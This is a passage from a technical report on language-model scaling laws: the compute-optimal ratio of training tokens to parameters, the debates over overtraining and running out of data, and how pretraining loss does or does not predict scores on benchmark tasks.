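where N is the count without embeddings. By this formula, a model that grows from 1 million to 100 million parameters in Kaplan and colleagues' count grows only about 21-fold in total. The best size therefore seems to grow much faster with compute than it really does.

To check that this was enough to explain the disagreement, Pearce and Song used the 2022 Hoffmann formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering the range of sizes studied in 2020. They then counted parameters and compute without the embeddings and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with the unrounded constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

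In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one suspected fault after another, using over 900 training runs in all. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, then lowered it by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments.

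| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in the compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% in the largest of these models and 90% in the smallest. Pearce and Song identified much the same error.

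Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. To get through it, small models had to train on more text than they needed, so the best model size looked too small at low compute budgets and seemed to climb steeply as the budget grew. Tuning mattered for a similar reason. Each update to a model's parameters used about half a million tokens, so the smallest models received only a few hundred updates during training.

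Lowering the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected was the cause, moved the exponent by only about 0.03. The fit in the last row matches their result without that change. When that fit is extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the optimal model size is within 15% of Chinchilla's.

Both explanations come from experiments on small models. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result towards 20, but they checked for this and judged the effect to be small. All the faults they found matter less as models grow, because the output layer becomes a negligible part of the model and a fixed warm-up becomes a short part of the run. The exponent of 0.73 was therefore a fair description of small runs under one set of training choices, but it was badly wrong when developers extended it to models a hundred times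 larger.

### How robust the figure of 20 is

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could still rely on the 2022 advice after so many corrections. They had found another discrepancy. For all 50 models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed, the reported parameter count differs from the one the standard formula gives for the model's listed dimensions. The gap averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. A formula with five blocks of attention parameters per layer, instead of the usual four, matches 44 of the 50 reported counts.

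The discrepancy had little effect on the best ratio, which stayed near 20 tokens per parameter when Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the formula with each of the three sets of counts. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the reported counts and by about 0.6 with the standard counts.

They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of data to model size but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number affected the result more, because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage than those of big ones. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million, moved α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is an error of this kind, which is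 why it distorted the 2020 result so much.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla guidance is durable. Their tests support this for errors in counting parameters, but all of their fits use the same training runs and the same additive formula, and changing either can change the ratio.

Videau and colleagues show how much the choice of formula can change the recommended ratio. Including their sixth constant, k, changes the fitted values of the constants that determine the best ratio, although k itself does not appear in the formula for that ratio. When fitted to another group's 404 runs and extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the six-constant formula recommends between 20 and 40. To check which was closer, they used the measured losses to estimate where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce the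 loss equally, without assuming either formula. These estimates also gave 20 to 40 tokens per parameter.

In those runs, the best ratio falls by about 22% for each tenfold increase in compute, according to the six-constant formula. In Meta's own runs, the same formula shows it rising by nearly a fifth. Videau and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and the model design, and say that learning rates and batch sizes can also shift the apparent optimum. A ratio of 20 seems to be a good estimate for models and text like DeepMind's in 2022, and a reasonable first guess elsewhere.

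### Large models and parameter counts after 2020

Kaplan and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that "Big models may be more important than big data." Over the next two years, developers built models in line with this. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the period, and the ratios of data to model size can be calculated from their list.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
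|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, model size tripled while the amount of training text shrank slightly. Chinchilla then beat MT-NLG on most of the tests given to both models, with less than a seventh of its parameters.

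Parameter count was then a popular measure of progress, and it was natural to forecast it from compute. The forecast depends heavily on the exponent. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 exponent of 0.73 predicts models 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.5 predicts models only 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be compute-optimal only at around 10²⁶ operations, roughly 200 times what Gopher used. A forecaster who assumed the 2020 exponent would have expected such models far sooner, and might have taken their absence as a sign that progress had stalled.

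At least one forecaster flagged the problem. The web page *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) roughly estimates whether future training runs would be feasible, with feedback from Jared Kaplan among others. By mid-2022 its author had added a note that the analysis of scaling laws did not take Chinchilla into account, and that the effect on the estimates was still unchecked.

### Training past the optimum

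Training a model on more than Chinchilla's compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter still lowers the loss, but a developer with a larger compute budget would lower it more by also enlarging the model. Many readers took the ratio as the amount of text a model can absorb, which nothing in the derivation supports.

Meta trained its Llama 3 8B model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Under the refitted Hoffmann constants, an 8-billion-parameter model has about 0.34 nats of reducible loss after 160 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and 0.20 after 15 trillion. Training past the supposed stopping point of 20 tokens per parameter therefore removes about 40% of the remaining reducible loss. These loss figures are only illustrative, because Meta's text, tokenization and training methods differed from DeepMind's.

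Developers overtrain because a small model is cheaper to run. Generating or reading a token takes about 2N operations, so a model that handles T tokens over its lifetime costs about

6ND + 2NT

in total. When T is large, it pays to lower N and make up for it with a larger D. The table compares two models that have the same predicted loss under the refitted constants.

| | Overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
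|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 0.65 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Compute per token in use (operations) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |

The overtrained model takes 5.5 times as much compute to train but less than a quarter as much to run. It uses less compute in total once users have put about 11 trillion tokens through it. A more mildly overtrained model reaches that point sooner.

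In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) analysed this trade-off by calculating the model size and amount of training text that minimize compute or cost for a given quality and expected demand. They concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests. They also trained 47 models to test the idea, and quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the supposed limit.

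In the same experiments, Sardana and colleagues found that a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimates how much extra text helps at extreme ones. The real 8-billion-parameter model would therefore match a compute-optimal model somewhat smaller than the table's 34 billion, and the saving in use would be smaller too. Epoch AI's web version of *Chinchilla Scaling* also notes that Sardana and colleagues originally relied on the poorly fitted 2022 constants. Those constants change the best combination of model size and data, but the argument for smaller models holds under any constants, as long as running the model costs something.

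This is consistent with the earlier work. Kaplan and colleagues noted in an appendix that a smaller model is useful when the cost of running it matters, and Hoffmann and colleagues listed cheaper use among Chinchilla's advantages. The mistake is to assume that developers follow the compute-optimal rule. An analyst who knew only that Llama 3 8B had 8 billion parameters, and multiplied by 20, would have guessed 160 billion training tokens and underestimated its training compute by a factor of about 94. This would be a serious error for a regulator whose thresholds depend on compute.

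### Forecasts of running out of text

Some people also used the rule to argue that AI would soon run short of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 200 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted that their projections called for far more text than anyone was then using. In July 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in a widely read post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that data had replaced model size as the main constraint on language models.

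According to the Epoch AI team, the post exaggerates the data shortage because it used Hoffmann and colleagues' flawed constants. Limited data accounts for about two-thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss with the published constants and about half with the refitted ones. The error is much larger for bigger models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the compute-optimal amount of training data is 193 trillion tokens with the published constants, 109 trillion with the unrounded ones and 16 trillion with the refitted ones. Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of training curves gave 21 trillion.

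This error affects forecasts less if they start from compute instead of model size. For a fixed compute budget, a higher ratio also means a smaller model, so tripling the ratio multiplies the text required by only the square root of three, about 1.7.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful attempt to predict when the shortage will arrive. It compares the projected growth of training sets with an estimate of all the public text that people have written. The original version projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The 2024 revision projects that models will train on roughly the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain, because overtraining uses more text for the same compute. Llama 3 8B used about ten times as many tokens as a compute-optimal model with the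 same budget would have.

Villalobos and colleagues present these dates as the point where one input stops growing, and do not predict that progress will end there. They say it could continue through synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and more efficient use of text. The first year of their range is nearly over. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell faster in 2026 than before, so any shortage had not visibly slowed that company by November.

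The Hoffmann formula predicts that a limit on data slows improvement without suddenly stopping it. Suppose a developer keeps enlarging the model but is limited to 15 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the data term stays at 0.03 nats, so the loss can still fall to within 0.03 nats of the irreducible loss, E. This prediction extrapolates to very large models trained on relatively little text, where additive formulas are least reliable.

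Developers can also use the same text more than once. None of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs completed a full pass through their text, so their constants don't measure the effect of repetition. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues accounted for it by converting repeated tokens into a smaller number of "effective" new ones. In their experiments, up to about four passes through the text worked nearly as well as new text, but the benefit of further passes eventually fell to nothing. Forecasters who count each token only once therefore predict too early a date for running out of text, but assuming unlimited repetition is also unfounded.

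### Data quality and sparse models

The best ratio also depends on what the text contains, although researchers disagree about how much. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their parabola analysis on web text and on code, and both times found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2024 that higher-quality text shifts the optimum towards larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. On OpenWebText2, they found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.578, which they attributed to the quality of the collection.

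Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's result came from repetition, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens and DeepSeek's runs probably went through it several times. They also question a result in the opposite direction from MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models. MiniCPM's developers found a best ratio well above 20 and credited improvements in model design since 2022, but Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still ended up close to 20. Neither dispute is settled, and both show that a difference in training methods can easily be mistaken for a property of the text.

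A larger change in design can move the optimum more clearly. Porian and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network that researchers tested on images. With that exponent, the data should grow much faster than the model.

The ratio is ambiguous for sparse models because a mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for any one token. Training compute depends on the active count, while the total affects how much the model can store. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per total parameter, which looks almost exactly compute-optimal, or 400 per active parameter, which looks heavily overtrained.

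The Hoffmann formula was fitted only to dense models, in which every parameter is active, so it cannot be used to decide whether to count total or active parameters in a sparse model. An earlier DeepMind study of sparse models does not settle the question either, because it trained every model on the same number of tokens. It found that the advantage of adding experts shrinks as models grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the fixed token count could understate the benefit of sparse designs, just as using a single training schedule might have led Kaplan and colleagues to misjudge the value of data.

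## From loss to performance on tasks

The compute-optimal ratio only minimises loss, but people use language models to answer questions, write programs and check contracts. To predict how well a model will do these tasks, a forecaster also needs to know how loss relates to the score on each task. That relationship is close enough on some tasks to predict a large model's score to within two percentage points, but researchers have found no usable relationship on others.

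### Why average loss can miss an ability

Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a piece of reasoning, such as the choice of theorem in a proof. A new model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.01 to 0.9 and predicts everything else as before. The loss on the decisive token falls by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats, but the average loss over all 10,000 tokens falls by only 0.00045 nats.

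The model now gets the step right nine times in ten instead of once in a hundred, but the drop in its average loss would be too small to see on a loss curve. The scatter that Czech and colleagues found around fitted curves is at least 20 times larger than this drop. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, about 1.6% more compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by the same amount. A model can also lower its average loss by 0.05 nats by predicting punctuation and stock phrases better, while the probability it gives the decisive token stays at 0.01.

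Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can reach the same average loss in different ways. For example, in a text of two tokens, one model might give each token a probability of 0.5, while another gives the first a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 0.25. Both have an average loss of 0.69 nats per token, but the second model is better at any task that depends on the first token and worse at any that depends on the second.

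If a long task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of completing it is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step (nats) | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 99% |

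On a 100-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by 0.009 nats and raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. Going from 90% to 95% lowers the loss six times as much, but the model still almost always fails. Real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so their success rate rises less steeply. Even so, the same reduction in loss can barely change the success rate at one level of reliability and raise it greatly at another.

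There is also a theoretical reason to expect loss and ability to improve together. Ten times more data changes a model's behaviour a lot but barely changes its loss. Arora and Goyal argue that this is because a model's misunderstandings show up only in the part of its loss above the entropy of text, which roughly halves when data and parameters both grow tenfold. They imagine testing a model's understanding with multiple-choice questions inserted into ordinary text, and assume that its average loss on these questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of this excess. From this they derive that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. But the assumption concerns an average over all kinds of text, so one rare skill can still lag far behind or suddenly improve.

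### Predicting scores in two stages

Forecasters usually predict a task score by first using a scaling law to estimate loss from compute, or from model size and data. They then convert that loss into a score with a second curve, fitted to models that researchers have already tested.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, built this second curve from a set of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of text. They found that the average error on a group of tasks followed

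error = ε − k e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on C4, the collection of web text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error shrinks. Using runs that took 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations in total, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. That model took 20 times as much compute as all the runs in the fit. Predicting loss was cheaper, and runs with less than a tenth of that compute were enough.

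Because loss cannot fall below the irreducible term E, this formula implies that predicted error cannot fall below ε − k e^(−γE). The uncertainty in E carries over to this minimum, which also assumes that the exponential curve continues down to losses that no model has reached. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the minimum as a limit on what models can do.

Gadre and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions. They kept 17 of 46 tasks, those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points or more. They also predicted the average over these tasks, because single tasks were harder to predict.

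Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, took on the harder problem of predicting tasks one at a time. Instead of average loss on general text, they used task loss, the loss on the words of the correct answer given the question. This avoids much of the dilution in the 10,000-token example, because it leaves out all the unrelated text. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to the task loss and then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

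accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constants a, b, k and L₀ differ from task to task. The curve is flat near the score from random guessing at high loss and levels off near 100% at low loss.

"Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders" used 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, a 57-subject exam. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The largest errors, about 17% of the true score, were on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

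Bhagia and colleagues needed the intermediate loss to predict accuracy well, because their average error was more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data.

However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that task loss requires a closed set of answers and may not track the performance people care about. A researcher can measure the probability a model gives to the right answer to a quiz question, but a request for a persuasive essay or a large program has no such answer.

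### How often the relationship holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' results for all 46 tasks. They found that the score closely follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential, on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction partway, scattered too widely to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

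This doesn't contradict Gadre and colleagues' accurate forecast, even though both results come from the same models. Irregularities in individual tasks can cancel out when results are averaged, and the forecast left out the tasks on which small models had done worst.

The 39% is not an estimate for AI tasks in general. The largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks may have been too hard for any of them to show a trend. Lourie and colleagues found a related problem when they compared these models, which came from Gadre and colleagues, with those of a second study. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. The trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

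Small changes in the set-up also changed the results. On CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, the trend changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in the other study, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of questions about short passages, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their scores were the same in both comparisons.

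Inverse scaling, where scores get worse as models grow, is the clearest exception to the guarantee reading. Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in 2023. In one kind of task, the prompt asks for a famous saying with a different last word. A model that has learned the saying well predicts ordinary text better but is also more likely to give the usual ending. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) gives a more general reason to expect such cases. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text will continue, and people make mistakes when they write, so a better predictor will sometimes reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. On some tasks, though, scores fall with model size and then recover in still larger models, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling.

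### Equal loss with different training text

Much of the variation between models with similar losses comes from what they were trained on. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained models of two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, on three collections of text, and added public models from other groups. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed

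task loss = K (text loss − E₁)^c + E₂

where K and c are fitted constants. The formula has two irreducible terms, one for the general text and one for the task, and both depend on the training text. A single E for "language" has no place in it.

Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the design or tokeniser usually had little effect, and changing the model size, context length or learning rate had almost none. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, the Pile is a mixture of many kinds of text (here without copyrighted material), and HellaSwag is a test of predicting how a description of an everyday scene continues.

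| Design | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but the Pile model is much better on the exam questions in MMLU, and the C4 model is better on HellaSwag. The C4 model also beats the FineWeb-Edu model on HellaSwag, although its loss on educational text is 0.4 higher. Models of different designs trained on the same text have much more similar results, though the two C4 models still differ in their loss on MMLU.

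These results concern the loss on correct answers, which can fall while a model still picks wrong answers. One of the Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss there followed the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention an exception, found by another group, in which models that start out shallow and gain layers during training convert loss into accuracy at a different rate.

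Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the same idea with actual scores. They trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, three of them on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted scores against loss, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

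Earlier studies had seemed to show the opposite. In 2023, for example, Hong Liu and colleagues showed that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Du and colleagues reply that those studies mostly tested models after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), and that Liu's theory covers only models already close to their lowest possible loss.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) uses the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the pattern that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, as long as the training data stay the same, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. This is very useful to a developer choosing between two designs, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

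### The dispute over sudden abilities

Since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, researchers have disputed whether new abilities arrive without warning. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and say that further scaling may produce more of them. In their charts, scores on tasks such as multi-step reasoning stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply.

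In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten tokens of an answer are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they replotted the results with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

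This argument helps forecasters, who can anticipate a jump by tracking the probability of each token. The jump still matters, because a user who needs a correct ten-digit number gets no benefit from nine correct digits.

Later work has defended the claim that abilities can appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks that still show jumps under other measures, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the test that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to count emergent abilities. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would fall short of their threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

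*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment on small models that learned addition. The experiment measured each model's loss on the token it predicted worst, which changes smoothly as the model's predictions change. Models that differed only in their random starting point still fell into separate groups, some good at the task and some bad. With one run at each size, a chart could show a sudden jump simply because the larger model had a luckier start.

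Du and colleagues make the strongest case for real thresholds in language models. On eight of their 12 sets of questions, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. Two of these four sets are exam questions, in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and the other two are mathematics word problems. For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct choice, which is a continuous quantity, and still found the threshold.

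The format of the questions may explain part of it. Bhagia and colleagues write that models can't reliably choose between lettered options until they have several billion parameters. When they instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, much smaller models showed measurable progress, which let them predict MMLU scores. But Du and colleagues found that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test whose prompts resemble MMLU's, so format can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that the exams are harder.

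As of October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Du and colleagues now define an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack, which doesn't require a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a group that attributes the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

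### Abilities in the last sliver of loss

If an ability has a loss threshold, a scaling law can estimate the model size needed to reach it. Du and colleagues combine a threshold η with the simple law L = E + (N₀/N)^α, which holds when the amount of training data is fixed. The ability appears once

N ≥ N₀ (η − E)^(−1/α)

The model size required to reach a threshold depends on the gap between that threshold and the irreducible term, E. With α at 0.34, a gap one-tenth as large requires about 870 times as many parameters. An ability with a threshold below E would be out of reach at any size. Using this to support the limit reading would require a precise value of E and a known threshold for an ability that no model yet has. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another company's models, because their losses are measured on different text.

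Three years earlier, nostalgebraist had raised the same problem without the formula. The post sets out an argument, common among enthusiasts at the time, that scaling up models like GPT-3 would lead to human-level AI. It has four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities.
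4. The abilities will arrive fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and doubts the fourth. Most of the important abilities might lie in the last tiny sliver of loss just above the entropy of text, where the differences between models would be too small to measure without a much larger test set. Reaching that sliver could take so much compute that the loss followed its scaling law perfectly for decades while the abilities failed to appear.

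The argument shows that a loss curve alone cannot support a forecast of human-level AI, and it doesn't depend on any particular constant. But it fits later developments badly. The mathematics and exam abilities in Du and colleagues' experiments appeared while the loss was still falling steadily. In the post, nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would add no fundamentally new strengths to those of GPT-2, which later models have disproved. The post was an unfinished draft, published with a note withdrawing full support for some of its claims.

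The post also points out that when a larger model does better on a prompted test, it may have become better at the task, better at guessing from the prompt what the task is, or both. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller. The curve relating loss to scores therefore partly reflects how researchers present the tasks.

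### Forecasting without a fixed formula

A single formula may be the wrong tool for tasks that scale in so many different ways. Hu and colleagues instead used a small neural network that learns from past training runs how scores tend to develop. They trained it on 144 runs across six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 separate tokens to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

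Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though that curve used the true later losses. Both the S-shaped curve and a more flexible formula had about four times their normal error on unfamiliar model families.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the network with average probabilities instead of separate ones, and another with no information about loss. The version without loss information was more accurate than the one with averages on eight of the ten standard benchmarks they list. For a forecaster who already had a model's early scores, the average added little or nothing. The separate probabilities did help, which supports the view that averaging discards useful information.

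The network predicts the end of a training run from its beginning, which is a different task from predicting the next generation of models. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, and the network may do worse when a new model goes far beyond anything in its training data.

### When loss is a usable predictor

The best evidence that loss can predict ability across companies comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested 31 public models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks in general knowledge, coding and mathematics. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, and the compressed size in bits per character is the model's loss in different units. Average benchmark scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. A model's score was typically about 3 points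 from the line.

These models had different training data, so the result is surprising given Mayilvahanan and colleagues' findings. One likely reason for the difference is that large commercial models all train on broad mixtures of web pages, books and code, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small models on one collection at a time. Another is that Huang and colleagues chose their conditions carefully. Those conditions are a good guide to when a forecaster can rely on loss.

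Loss predicts task performance better when it is measured on text that resembles the task. Huang and colleagues measured loss on web pages for general knowledge, on Python code for programming, and on mathematics papers for mathematics. When they used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general knowledge, the relationship was much weaker. Even a small mismatch weakened the correlation with MMLU scores, which was −0.89 for web pages and −0.93 for textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that code needs separate study because its strict rules make it very different from ordinary language.

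The models also have to be in the range where the test separates them. Huang and colleagues left out weak models, whose scores are mostly noise. The relationship was looser on HellaSwag because the average score was already above 80%, which left the models little room to differ. Noise during training is another warning sign. Bhagia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how much a task's loss fluctuated over a small model's last ten checkpoints and how hard the task was to predict for a large model.

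Finally, the scores have to reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Huang and colleagues excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which scored higher than their loss predicted, from their mathematics results after finding signs that the models had seen benchmark questions during training. The study also covers only base models, which have had no post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without changing pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning can do the same.

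A forecaster with a few medium-sized models can check most of these conditions by fitting the curve to all but the largest and testing whether it predicts the largest one's score. Outsiders can rarely do this with a company's published loss curve. OpenAI's curve shows its models' loss on the company's own code, so at best it is a guide to coding ability. The training text has also probably changed over the several years the curve covers, so a drop of 0.1 nats in 2026 may not bring the same gain in ability as it did in 2023.

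## Capability gains that pretraining loss does not record

Companies measure the loss on their published curves at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and before the finished model spends any time reasoning about its answers. Since 2024, reinforcement learning and this reasoning time have raised test scores so much that models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability. A loss curve can therefore stay flat during rapid progress, or fall steeply while capability scores continue on their old trend.

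### How scores rise while loss stands still

In the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known answer. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in its successful attempts. A model can improve a great deal this way while its predictions barely change. Suppose a base model solves a certain type of problem in 2% of attempts. Now imagine a second model that produces only the successful attempts, in the same proportions as the first. It solves the problem every time. On its answers, the base model's expected loss is higher than its own by

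ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9 nats

for the whole answer. If an answer has 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0004 nats per token. Real training is messier than this and can also teach methods the base model never used, but success can go from 2% to 100% without any large change in the probabilities of individual tokens.

The published curves leave out even this small change because they show only the base model's loss. Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't fix the problem, because training that rewards correct answers can make a model worse at predicting human text, which includes mistakes and digressions.

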